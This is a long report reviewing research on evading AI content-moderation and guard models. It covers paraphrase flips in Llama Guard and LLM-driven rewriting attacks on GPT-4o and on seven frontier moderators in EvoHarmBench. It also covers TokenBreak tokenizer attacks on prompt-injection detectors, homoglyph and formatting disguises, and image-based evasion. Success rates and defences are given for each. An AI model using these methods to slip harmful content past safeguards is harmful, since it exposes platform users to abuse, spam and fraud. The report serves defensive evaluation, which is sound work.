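The word "you" can lead a filter to flag a harmless comment. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared current models' verdicts with those of human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12.1% of those without a second-person word and 50.9% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 5.9% and 10.0% of these groups, respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

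The word "you" also helps Haiku reach correct verdicts. Yue and Vance took 1,000 toxic comments containing "you" or a related word and put them into the third person by a fixed rule. Nobody designed the rule to defeat a filter, but the share of comments that Haiku flagged still fell from 74.0% to 65.1%. Some of these changes may not be label flips in the strict sense, because an insult about someone is not quite the same as an insult to their face.

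*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, used 110 hateful posts without slurs that AutoMod had passed. The auditors replaced the names of groups in these posts with slurs for the same groups. They concluded that AutoMod relies on slurs as a sign of hate and so lets through hateful posts that contain none.

Models trained specifically for safety are sensitive to wording too. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open models that screen chatbot replies, including two versions of Llama Guard. They had a small language model paraphrase each reply several times and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. This happened to between 36% and 75% of the replies that a model had confidently rated unsafe, but to fewer than 1% of those it had confidently rated safe. The chance that any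 single paraphrase changes the label is therefore lower than these figures.

A writer can also leave out the hostile conclusion. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) rewrote explicit hate as reasonable-sounding arguments. They started from the conclusion, for example that a group should be expelled, and worked backwards to a widely shared value and a claim about the group. Only the value and the claim appear in the final text. The hostel comment might become a remark about residents' right to feel safe, followed by an allegation about crime near the hostel.

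The collection contains 4,745 such texts about 28 groups. Older hate-speech detectors, general language models and dedicated safety models all caught fewer of these than of the explicit versions. Detection improved significantly when Su and colleagues supplied the missing steps of the argument, which suggests that the models could recognise the conclusion but did not infer it from the original text. If a site's policy permits such arguments, a verdict of "safe" is correct under that policy even though the text is still hostile.

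### Checking that the harm survives

If a rewrite is no longer harmful, the classifier is correct to change its label. A study of rewording therefore needs evidence that the harm remains, which is harder to obtain than the classifier's label.

Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model to write the paraphrases and to judge whether they preserved the meaning. They checked this judge against pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Counting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but the judge then identified just 6.5% of the similar pairs. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access". A guard model that rates the second sentence much safer may simply be responding to the difference in meaning.

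Even a reliable judge of similarity could not establish that a reworded text is still harmful. Research on detoxification aims to rewrite hateful text so that the hate disappears and the rest of the meaning remains. The pipeline in *LLM in the Loop* (2025) asks a model whether a rewrite preserves the original meaning and also compares the two texts with a numerical similarity score. A non-toxic rewrite that passes these checks is a success for detoxification, but an evasion study that relied on the same checks would count it as a successful attack.

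In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers swapped words to try to make a classifier mistake positive texts for negative ones or the reverse. They succeeded about half the time, after an average of 10.9 tries. Independent annotators judged that only 58% of the successful rewordings kept the original sentiment, so the true success rate was closer to 29%.

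Automatic word swaps also changed how people labeled some texts. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered texts but 71.9% of altered ones. For five of the nine attack methods, they mislabeled more than a quarter of the altered texts.

The meaning that a rewording must keep also depends on the kind of content. A spammer can replace the whole story in a message as long as the recipient still calls the phone number, but the force of an insult may lie in the words that the classifier reacts to.

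### Rewriting with feedback on GPT-4o

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do the rewording. One model rewrites the text, receives the classifier's decision and a similarity score, and tries again up to eight times. In a more elaborate version, other models explain the decision and give advice for the next attempt.

The team attacked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. They took 100 texts for each of four tasks and 300 for a second spam collection, and attacked only those that the classifier had labelled correctly. An attack succeeded if the label changed and a model gave the rewrite a high enough similarity score, 7 out of 10 for GPT-4o. For comparison, the team ran an earlier attack that made small edits such as typos and synonyms, and another that planted instructions and a fake answer. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o.

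| Task | Rewriting with advice | Simpler rewriting | Planted instructions | Small edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

Small edits also rarely fooled Llama 3 70B, succeeding at most 1.2% of the time, while planted instructions succeeded in 38% to 100% of cases. Sultana and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater resistance to planted instructions to its training in the instruction hierarchy. That training has no bearing on rewording, because a reworded message contains no instruction. Their near-zero results apply only to that form of injection, since forged notes from security staff did fool the smaller GPT-4o mini.

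Defences that look for signs of tampering missed most of the rewrites. A test for unnatural text, set to wrongly flag at most 1% of ordinary messages, missed at least 77% of them. A language model instructed to spot manipulated text missed at least 92%, although a similar detector caught every planted instruction. Paraphrasing each message before classifying it restored the correct verdict for 22% to 40% of the spam text messages that GPT-4o had misclassified, but for fewer than 8% of the toxic comments, partly because models that avoid producing hateful text tend to tone it down when they paraphrase.

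The more elaborate attack cost about 7 cents per message with GPT-4o and the simpler one 1.5 cents. These costs would be high for a spammer who needed a new version for every recipient, but trivial if the same successful version could be sent to thousands.

### Softened text counted as success

The attack softens the texts it rewords in the same way. In the worked example for toxic comments, one model generates an instruction for another to remove aggressive, profane and derogatory language. The result is a firm complaint about a Wikipedia editor that contains no swearing, and GPT-4o's non-toxic label for it is arguably correct. In the hate-speech example, "this person" replaces a sexist insult. A false claim that a congressman was responsible for a government loan becomes a different claim, that he supported it, which needs its own fact-check.

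Sultana and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When they inspected the rewrites by hand, the toxic and hateful ones seemed less aggressive, and many spam messages had lost their links and phone numbers. They note that a spammer could put these back, but that would change the text the filter classifies, and they did not test the restored versions. They also did not ask independent readers to rate the rewrites. The success rates of 75% for toxic comments and 92–97% for hateful tweets therefore include an unknown number of texts that a site would have no reason to remove.

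The choice of similarity checker also mattered. With Llama 3 70B as the checker, the simpler attack appeared to beat the elaborate one on both spam tasks, with success rates of 74.0% to 63.5% and 75.4% to 61.3%. But many of its rewrites were short fragments of the original message, which Llama had wrongly scored as highly similar. Raising the required similarity score from 5 to 7 cut the elaborate attack's success on text-message spam from 62.9% to 40.6% with Llama as attacker, target and checker, but made little difference with GPT-4o. The team recommends GPT-4o as the checker.

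Simple numerical measures of similarity don't reliably show whether a rewording keeps the harmful meaning. One measure gave a score of 0.82 to two sentences, although one called a project a complete success and the other called the same project a complete failure. It gave only 0.29 to a spam message and a rewrite that changed the pretext but kept the phone number, although the rewrite would serve the spammer just as well.

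These doubts also affect the results on transfer, which means using a text that has fooled one classifier against another. Sultana and colleagues tested the successful rewrites on other classifiers not used in the attack, and between 68% and 100% worked again, depending on the task. Most of the new targets were small, older classifiers, and the percentages exclude rewrites that had failed the first time. Of the toxic comments that GPT-4o had originally caught, 75% fooled it after rewriting and 68.5% of those fooled the second classifier, so about 51% fooled both. Transfer rates would also be high if the rewriting had removed the harm, because any good classifier would then pass the text.

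In a separate test, GPT-4o reworded texts to make Llama 3 70B misjudge them, with access only to Llama's verdicts. The success rate ranged from 48% on one spam collection to 93% on hateful tweets. On toxic comments it was 53%, compared with 86% when Llama did the rewording itself.

### EvoHarmBench

Jian, Cui and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026. They work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, in a team that also develops its own moderation model.

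The experiment started with 5,002 real posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Every post had got past the platform's moderation before users reported it. A language model had selected the posts for signs of deliberate disguise, and professional moderators then recorded what each post really meant and how its author had disguised it. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and "traffic diversion", which means luring users to another service.

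The team grouped the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 with similar aims and disguises. The attack develops one rewriting strategy per cluster, which tests whether a strategy works on many posts rather than just one. In each of twelve rounds, a model rewrites all the posts in the cluster, the moderation model judges them, and another model proposes a new strategy. The program keeps the new strategy only if it scores higher than the old one.

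A rewrite must do two things to count. It has to get past the moderation model, and a judging model has to find that the harmful meaning is still recognisable:

success = the moderator passes the rewrite, and its readability score is at least 3 out of 5

success rate = successes ÷ all posts

A rewrite that is no longer harmful counts as a failure even if the moderator passes it. This rule addresses the problem of softened text in the earlier study, provided the judging model scores correctly.

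The table shows the results for seven leading models of the time. "One-shot" is the share of posts that each model missed before any rewriting.

| Moderation model | One-shot | After twelve rounds | Abuse only | Gambling and fraud only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 71.2% |
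| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 92.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 95.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 89.8% |

Pornography had the highest average, 91.7%. Traffic diversion reached 82.2% and spam 78.0%.

Abuse was the hardest category to disguise in *EvoHarmBench*, whereas hateful tweets were the easiest target in the GPT-4o study. The languages and models differ, but *EvoHarmBench*'s scoring rule probably explains part of the difference. An advertisement for a gambling site still works if readers can tell where to go, so its author can change almost everything else. Abuse loses its force when the wording becomes too mild or too obscure, and such a rewrite doesn't count as a success.

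### Static and adaptive tests

The one-shot column shows the results of a static test, in which each model judged the same fixed posts once. The seven models caught 61.6% of the posts on average. After twelve rounds, the attack had raised the share of posts the models missed by 42 percentage points, which is 68% of the share they had originally caught.

The success rate rose far more in some clusters. The seven models caught every original post in a cluster advertising gambling platforms, but after twelve rounds, 85.7% of the attempts in that cluster succeeded. In a cluster that steered people to social media accounts, the rate rose from zero to 94.2%. An operator who tested only the original posts would have missed both weaknesses.

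Most of the gain came in the early rounds, after which the curves levelled off. A limit on attempts would therefore have to be very low to be effective. The calculation later in this report covers how much damage a persistent sender can do to a moderation queue.

The prompts told the moderation models to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient, so as not to annoy ordinary users. Jian and colleagues point out that both tests used these prompts, so leniency alone cannot account for the increase. It may still have contributed, because disguising a post weakens the evidence against it, which makes a model with a lenient prompt more likely to pass it. A stricter prompt might narrow the gap but produce more false positives. The study did not test a stricter prompt or measure false positives.

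### How much help the attacker had

After every round, the attack received each moderation verdict and the model's written reason for it. A real platform might tell users it removed a post, but it would rarely explain which clue led to the removal. The attack also refined its strategies on the same posts used for the final score. The study did not test the finished strategies on new posts, where they might work less well.

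To test transfer, the team took 1,000 final rewrites developed against one model and gave them to another. The success rate was between 48.7% and 55.4% when the new target was GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models had missed 31.7% to 37.1% of the original posts, so rewriting raised the success rate by 14 to 21 points, compared with 36 to 41 points against a model that supplied feedback. Roughly half of the benefit therefore carried over to a model that the attacker had never consulted. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the GPT-4o study offers, because the targets were current at the time and the sample included rewrites that had previously failed.

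The results also depend heavily on the attacking model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the team chose because it refuses fewer such requests, reached 73.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-32B reached 39.9%, barely more than the 37.1% that Gemini missed without any rewriting. GPT-5.5 reached only 12.3% because it refused, gave a warning or produced a harmless text in 79.5% of cases. The team changed the judging model at the same time, so part of the difference may come from stricter or looser scoring. The 80.3% figure reflects the particular attacker as much as the seven moderators, and a more capable attacker that did not refuse might do better.

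The choice of posts also limits the conclusions. All 5,002 had already escaped one filter, so they don't represent harmful posts in general, and the one-shot miss rate of 38.4% would probably be lower on ordinary harmful posts. An operator can't use these figures to estimate what share of all harmful posts an attacker could get through. However, experienced spammers also build on existing material, and these posts show the kind they work with.

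All the posts are in Chinese. Many of the disguises replace characters with others that sound alike or split characters into their parts, which gives writers options that English lacks. Jian and colleagues expect the underlying weakness to appear in other languages but did not test any. The experiment also covers more than rewording, and its results do not separate the effect of new phrasing from that of altered characters.

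### Is 80.3% a lower bound?

Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound on what people would find. Their human annotators checked 438 rewrites that had passed the moderation models. They found the harmful meaning in 228 of the 272 rewrites (83.8%) that the judging model had counted as successes, and in 128 of the 166 (77.1%) that it had rejected.

The rate of 80.3% therefore includes some failures and leaves out some successes. Out of 100 rewrites, 80.3 would count as successes, but at the annotators' rate, about 13 of these would be failures. The claim of a lower bound holds only if successes among the 19.7 uncounted rewrites make up for them. Since 77.1% of 17 is 13, roughly 17 of the uncounted rewrites, or about 86%, would have to have passed the moderator.

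The study doesn't report that share for the seven leading models. In the validation sample, which covered all thirteen models, it was roughly two-thirds. (The paper gives 272 supposed successes in a table but 260 in the text.) At two-thirds, people would confirm a success rate of about 77%. The rate would be 67% if no uncounted rewrite had passed, and 82% or 83% if all of them had. The lower bound is unproven, but correcting for the judge's errors would not change the overall finding.

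The readability test is a more serious limitation. The judging model is given the original post along with the rewrite, and the original reveals the hidden meaning. The annotators also had to judge whether the rewrite still conveyed the original intent. An ordinary user sees only the rewrite. The pass mark of 3 out of 5 is also lenient. For posts that give contact details, a 3 means that a person could recover most of them, but only with considerable reasoning. A determined gambler might make that effort, but most people would not. The success rate therefore measures how many rewrites a reader could decode with the original at hand, and the share that an ordinary user would understand is probably smaller. Experiments on altered characters have tested human recognition more directly.

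### Training as a defence

Training on more examples did little to stop the attack in tests by Jian and colleagues. They trained three small open models on 5,000 posts from a working moderation platform, half of them harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% on Qwen3-4B, barely changed on Qwen3-8B (91.2% to 91.4%), and rose from 90.6% to 92.5% on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

The totals changed little after training, but individual categories changed more. Training cut the success rate of disguised pornography against Qwen3-4B from 98.6% to 79.0%, but raised the rate for spam against DeepSeek-V2-Lite from 72.3% to 84.4%. The training data consisted of fixed posts with yes-or-no labels. The models apparently learned to recognise certain expressions, and the attack could then use others.

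Training on disguised text seems to help more. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from the same Alibaba team, describes models trained on a large amount of safety material, including deliberately evasive posts. The team tested them with a similar attack and multiplied the share of rewrites that got through by a score for how well they kept the original meaning, so lower is better. This figure fell from 27.7% to 20.6% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 34.4% to 28.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

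The improvement was uneven. For the larger model, the score for pornography fell from 35.3% to 16.8%, but the score for abuse fell only from 17.5% to 16.7%. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 22.3% overall, close to the specialised model's 20.6%. Alibaba's team built the model, the training data and the test, and all three cover the same kinds of disguise. *EvoHarmBench* tested thirteen models but not the *Yuvion LLM* models, so there is no result for them under its twelve-round attack.

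Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. The average flip rate fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian, an IBM model. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose by 2 points for both models.

When the models were trained to match the average score of each group of paraphrases, they became consistent by rating almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The better method sets the target closer to the less safe scores in most groups. The team also tried the trained models on styles they had not seen before, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six changed fewer confident "unsafe" verdicts than before, but three changed more confident "safe" ones, which could mean more false positives for people who write in unusual styles. Pinneri and Louizos did not test the models against anyone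 trying to fool them.

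## Experiments with altered characters and page layout

A writer can also keep every word of a comment and change only the characters or their position on the page. Many of the disguises in *EvoHarmBench* worked this way. A person would read the same sentence in the altered hostel comment, perhaps with an odd letter or strange spacing, but the classifier would receive quite different input.

### What a reader sees and what a model receives

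A computer stores each character as a number, and two characters that look identical to a reader can have different numbers, as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" do. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, calls such look-alikes homoglyphs. Other characters have a number but no visible shape.

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words often form a single token, while rarer words are split into several. *Adversarial Tokenization* gives the example of "penguin", which the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 cuts into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" would also be possible. Both splits spell the same word, but they give the model different token sequences, and it was trained almost entirely on the first.

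If a small change in spelling alters how the tokenizer splits a word, unfamiliar fragments replace the token that the classifier associates with spam or abuse. A large model's training data probably contains enough misspellings for it to identify the word, but a small classifier may not recognise it.

### TokenBreak

In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) of the security company HiddenLayer describe an attack built on this weakness. They found the attack when a detector of prompt injection (planted instructions) missed a familiar command after they altered one word. Their full paper, *TokenBreak* (2025), covers nine classifiers for spam, toxicity and prompt injection. Whether the attack worked depended on the type of tokeniser. It succeeded against models with two common types, Byte-Pair Encoding (BPE) and WordPiece, but not against models with Unigram.

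The BPE, WordPiece and Unigram tokenisers all kept the word "instructions" as one token when it was spelled normally. After a small addition, BPE and WordPiece each cut it into three fragments, while Unigram still kept "instruction" in one piece.

BPE builds tokens by joining neighbouring characters in an order learned from its training text. WordPiece starts at the beginning of a word, takes the longest piece it knows, and continues with the rest. With either method, an extra letter can join its neighbours and shift all the cuts that follow. Unigram compares complete ways of cutting up the text and picks the most probable:

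probability of a cut = probability of token 1 × probability of token 2 × …

Suppose "instruction" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a stray letter 1 in 1,000. Cutting the text into those two tokens has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Three fragments with a probability of 1 in 5,000 each would come to 1 in 125 billion, so Unigram keeps the word whole and leaves the stray letter on its own. (These probabilities are invented, but real vocabularies also favour common words.)

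Each model family comes with its own tokeniser, so a buyer can learn a good deal about a filter's susceptibility by asking which family it belongs to. Evans and colleagues found that BERT and DistilBERT, which use WordPiece, and RoBERTa, which uses BPE, were all susceptible, while DeBERTa-v2 and DeBERTa-v3, which use Unigram, resisted. HiddenLayer has an interest in this advice because it sells a tool that identifies a model's family, but the advice is easy to follow without the tool.

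An operator who can't replace a susceptible model can put a Unigram tokeniser in front of it and translate the resulting pieces into tokens in the model's vocabulary. In *TokenBreak*, this cut the attack's success rate from 33% to 13% without retraining.

Unigram models can fail too, however. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) tried other edits on Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2, which uses a Unigram tokeniser. The detector rated a planted command 99.7% likely to be malicious. After he changed some punctuation, it rated a similar command 98.9% likely to be safe. The model's software also removes spaces before splitting the text into tokens, so a neighbouring word can change where the splits fall, much as "now here" becomes "nowhere". Chester reports a handful of examples but no success rate.

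Chester thinks model size also matters. Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, and he expects far larger models to reconstruct the broken words easily. If so, the attack would be less of a concern for general language models, most of which use BPE, than for a site that screens comments with a small classifier first.

### Harmful phrases that people can still read

Yang and colleagues instead hid short toxic sentences inside glowing reviews of hotels, restaurants, films, music and products, then used formatting and layout to make the toxic words stand out. Readers notice the words that look different, while a classifier receives one long sequence of mostly pleasant tokens.

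The team started with 108 combinations of formatting, position and ways of dividing the words, and needed to know which ones people could read. In the first of two surveys, 120 participants compared pairs of passages that hid the same toxic sentence in different ways, and chose the passage where the sentence was easier to recognise. This left 21 combinations.

In the second survey, 250 people each read 21 passages on a phone and said whether they recognised the harmful content fully, partly or not at all. Anyone who reported recognising it also had to type the harmful words. The researchers compared these answers with the hidden sentences, first with software and then by hand. Some people had typed words from the surrounding review instead, and the researchers counted these cases as failures. Average recognition was 83% by the participants' own account and 80% after checking. The best combination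 reached 92%, and the team kept the ten that reached at least 80%.

People who expect to find something harmful may imagine it. To test this, the team gave two more groups only harmless passages, with the same warning and question. Participants wrongly reported harm in 2.7% of judgments in one group and 3.4% in the other, so guessing explains little of the result. The warning may still have made people read more carefully than they would while scrolling through reviews, and Yang and colleagues accept that their figures describe informed, attentive readers.

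The toxic sentences had at most ten words and came from AdvBench, a standard research collection. The table shows the share of these sentences that six of the moderation systems detected before alteration and after one attempt with the most readable combination.

| System | Hate, before | Hate, after | Insults, before | Insults, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 86.8% | 11.8% | 60.9% | 11.6% |
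| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 11.8% | 92.0% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 4.4% | 89.1% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 95.6% | 2.9% | 77.5% | 1.5% |
| Perspective | 77.9% | 1.5% | 61.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.2% | 0% | 74.6% | 0% |

The paper's headline result is stronger, with detection below 1% across thirteen systems and human recognition above 86%. It counts an attack as successful if any of three attempts per sentence passes, so it is the more relevant figure for a site that lets people resubmit freely. For a site that suspends an account after the first blocked comment, the table is the better guide. In the table, Azure still caught 12% to 17% of the altered texts, depending on the kind of harm.

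Four older BERT-type classifiers, which the team tested separately, were harder to fool. They caught only 60% to 69% of the unaltered sentences, but still caught 12% to 16% after three attempts. That is weak protection, but it shows that a newer model with better scores on ordinary text can be easier to fool.

Conventional attacks that misspell or swap words were much less effective. They got 8% to 10% of the sentences past GPT-4o, but the model had missed 0% to 11% of the unaltered ones, depending on the category, so the attacks may have had almost no effect on it.

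### How much of the effect comes from formatting?

Much of the attack's success comes from the pleasant review around the toxic sentence. Mixing the toxic words into harmless text without special formatting got about 70% of them past Perspective, and adding the formatting raised the figure to 99%. The mixing resembles the dilution attack in *ICL-Evader*.

Yang and colleagues credit the increase to the visual cues, but a coloured background can't affect a classifier that receives only plain text. The codes that produce the formatting may also have reached the classifier and caused it to misjudge the text. The cause matters to an operator because such codes are easy to remove, whereas one threat in a long, friendly review is hard to recognise. The formatting clearly helps human readers, who might otherwise miss the toxic words.

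Perspective and Azure give a score, and the team normally treated anything above 0.5 as toxic. Even the best alternative threshold gave limited protection, and large changes to the threshold made the systems much less accurate on a balanced mix of harmless and toxic text.

### Where such formatting can appear

An attacker can only use formatting that the site will display. Yang and colleagues counted how many of the ten readable combinations ordinary users could post on five platforms. X and Discord allowed all ten, Stack Overflow nine, Reddit six and YouTube five. Four of the six on Reddit looked different from the versions in the survey, so the team left them out of its analysis. Not every site offers highlighting, but without it the attack still reached 100% evasion against some systems in three attempts, with recognition of at least 84%.

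Length limits also matter, since a post on X has room for only 280 characters by the team's figures, too few for a long, harmless review, while a YouTube comment can run to 10,000. A newspaper that accepts only plain text in its comment box removes bold type and colour, but capital letters remain, and about 80% of participants could still read a version that relied on them.

The team queried the moderation systems directly and posted nothing on a live platform, so the results don't reflect other checks, such as an account's history or reports from readers.

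### Cleaning the text before classification

The obvious defence is normalisation, which means converting text to a standard form before classifying it. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, defines several normalisation procedures, some of which replace decorative letters with plain ones. These procedures leave many look-alikes from different alphabets unchanged, because a Cyrillic letter is a separate letter, not a decorated Latin one. A filter therefore also needs a table that pairs each look-alike with the letter it resembles.

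Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how well cleaning the text works. They tested nine detectors of AI-written text rather than moderation filters, so the accuracy figures may not carry over, but the cleaning works the same way on any text. Removing invisible characters restored 97% of the altered documents exactly, and every detector returned to its normal performance. Replacing look-alike characters brought detection back to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. Collapsing extra spaces restored at least 90%.

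Cleaning also protected human writers from false accusations. Invisible characters can enter a text by accident, for instance when somebody copies it from a formatted page. One detector, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, flagged 98% of them once they contained invisible characters. Cleaning brought the rate back to 1%.

A larger table of look-alikes was worse than a small one. Unicode's own list has 1,861 entries that map to ordinary keyboard characters, and it replaced 98% of the substituted characters, against 62% for a table of 47 pairs. But it also changed 15% of clean documents, against 3% for the small table, and it increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors, while the small table caused no such increase. The small table had an advantage, though, because Shill and Nandi chose its entries to cover the substitutions in their test. An attacker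 who knew the table could pick a character outside it.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on AI-written text, reports that cleaning the training examples removes alterations that a detector could learn from. The final version of its detector trains on raw text and cleans only the text it has to classify.

That paper's cleaning program also strips accents and every invisible formatting character. This may be fine for English, but it can change the meaning of text in other languages. Removing the tilde from the Spanish "año" ("year") produces "ano" ("anus"), so a filter could mistake a New Year's greeting for an obscenity. Invisible characters hold together some composite emoji, control how letters join in Persian and several South Asian scripts, and keep Arabic and English in the right order when they share a line. An operator can avoid some of the damage by cleaning only the copy sent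 to the classifier and publishing the original.

Normalisation can't restore a changed word. Shill and Nandi recovered none of the documents in which an attacker had replaced words with synonyms, and normalisation would have just as little to clean in text rewritten by a language model. It also doesn't reassemble a toxic sentence that someone has scattered through a hotel review in ordinary letters.

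### Judging a picture of the page

A text classifier processes tokens rather than the page people see. Because many current models accept images, a site can instead render a comment as it would appear on screen and have the model classify the image. Tests from 2026 suggest that this solves some problems and creates others.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Chinese text. The researchers altered characters in 980 short texts by writing each character's parts separately or replacing parts with similar symbols from other scripts. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them. The researchers then gave the texts to twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave ten of those models the same texts as images.

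Across all the tests, altering the texts raised the share of harmful texts that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other texts that they wrongly marked as harmful by 4.7 points. The models changed 24% of the verdicts they had got right, but accuracy fell by only 5 points because many wrong verdicts became right. Some of these changes may therefore have little to do with hidden meaning.

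The table shows the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct in a smaller set of 157 texts, for which the team had balanced the alterations.

| Alteration | Judged as text | Judged as image |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of characters written separately | 83.6% | 78.1% |
| Parts replaced with symbols from other scripts | 76.2% | 80.7% |

Images helped when the disguise used foreign symbols and hurt when it used pieces of Chinese characters. The columns cover slightly different sets of models, so small differences mean little. Warning the models that the text might contain disguised characters added between 1.0 and 1.5 points. The labels are also less reliable than the decimal places imply. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

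Models do much worse on images designed to fool them. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected or generated 1,700 images with harmful text that at least two of three annotators could read. Some images hid the words in scenery or faint colours, and others placed readable words in a misleading setting. GPT-5 passed 98.6% of the images as safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5%, and the largest Qwen3-VL model 90.4%. Failing to read the words only partly explains these errors. In the group with misleading settings, Gemini transcribed 64% of the harmful texts but still passed 84% of the images. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

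A picture of a comment also has to match what the user sees, which is hard because the same comment breaks into different lines on a phone and on a large monitor. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) found that whether a model detects a harmful word drawn with keyboard characters depends on the image's resolution. At full size, a model may read the small characters and miss the large word they form.

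Photographs pose a related problem because some image files contain extra brightness information that only certain screens display. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) tested six commercial moderation services on such files. The services judged the ordinary version and detected none of the sexual content that appeared on those screens. A moderator that works from a picture needs the version the user will see, which depends on the screen.

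Blind users may rely on a screen reader, which speaks the characters in the file, including text that web designers deliberately keep off the screen for screen-reader users. A moderator that judges only an image of the page would miss abuse placed in that text. But a rule that treated all off-screen text as suspicious would flag pages that designers had tried to make accessible.

### Odd characters as a warning sign

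A filter can also treat the disguise itself as evidence of an attack. Invisible characters have been used in attacks, including a 2026 phishing campaign, and most English comments don't need them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version, logging what was removed, and raising an alert if any of it is risky.

*Broken-Token* (2025) uses the tokeniser to detect disguised text by calculating the average number of characters per token. If the seven letters of "penguin" are split into two tokens, the average is 3.5. If a disguise split the word into five, the average would fall to 1.4. But a tokeniser makes long tokens only for character sequences that were common in its training text. Unusual surnames, dialect and less widely used languages also break into short tokens, so a single threshold would flag people who use them more often.

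Training a model on disguised content can teach it the same shortcut. Li and colleagues retrained a small image-reading model on half of their collection, and the share of disguised images it let through fell from 95.0% to 13.5%. The share from which it could extract the harmful text rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%, so it had apparently learned to recognise disguised images without learning to read most of them. False alarms on ordinary images rose from 1.6% to 8.2%. Asking a larger model to examine each image step by step was less effective. It reduced the share let through from 90.4% to 83.2% and raised false alarms from 1.5% to 4.2%.

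*ContiGuard* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors trained on a fixed set of text alterations become less effective as people invent new ones, and proposes updating the detector as each new kind appears.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual-looking text as a sign of harm, since people also mix scripts, write in dialect and play with typography for innocent reasons. When they altered only the words around the important ones, the models' false positives still rose by 4.8 points, which gives the warning some support. Their test excluded emoji, and Shill and Nandi used only English, so neither study measures how often such a filter would flag a Persian speaker or someone who ends every comment with heart emoji.

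An operator can limit the harm by using odd characters to decide which comments get a closer look, not which to block, but checking those comments still takes work. If 100,000 comments a day resembled the clean documents in Shill and Nandi's test, flagging every text that the small table changed would catch about 3,000 harmless comments, and the full Unicode list would catch 15,000.

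## Studies of fake customer reviews

The attacks described so far disguise a text that a filter would probably catch. A fake review usually needs no disguise. Suppose a café owner's cousin, who has never been to the café, writes, "Great coffee, friendly staff, will be back." The review contains no abuse, planted instructions or odd characters for a classifier to detect.

### One review, three labels

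A review site may want to know whether a review's writer was a customer (authenticity), whether the text breaks a rule, such as a ban on threats, and whether the opinion is positive or negative (sentiment). The answers can come in any combination. If a customer who got cold soup insults the waiter in a review, the review is authentic, negative and against the rules. A rival's polite but invented story about food poisoning is also negative, but it is inauthentic and its wording breaks no rule.

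Sentiment and rule-breaking are properties of the text, so a classifier may be able to detect them there. An attacker who flips a sentiment label, as in the film-review experiments with planted text, can distort a site's summary of customer opinion.

Whether a review is authentic depends on what happened outside the text. If a real customer and a fake reviewer posted the same sentence, a filter that uses only the text would have to give both reviews the same label. However good the model was, it would be wrong about one of them.

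Fake reviews contain some clues, since a person who has never visited a café has to invent the details, but people are poor at using these clues. *Combat AI With AI* (2023) lists earlier studies in which human judges were right 52% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Trained classifiers scored 85% or more on similar tasks.

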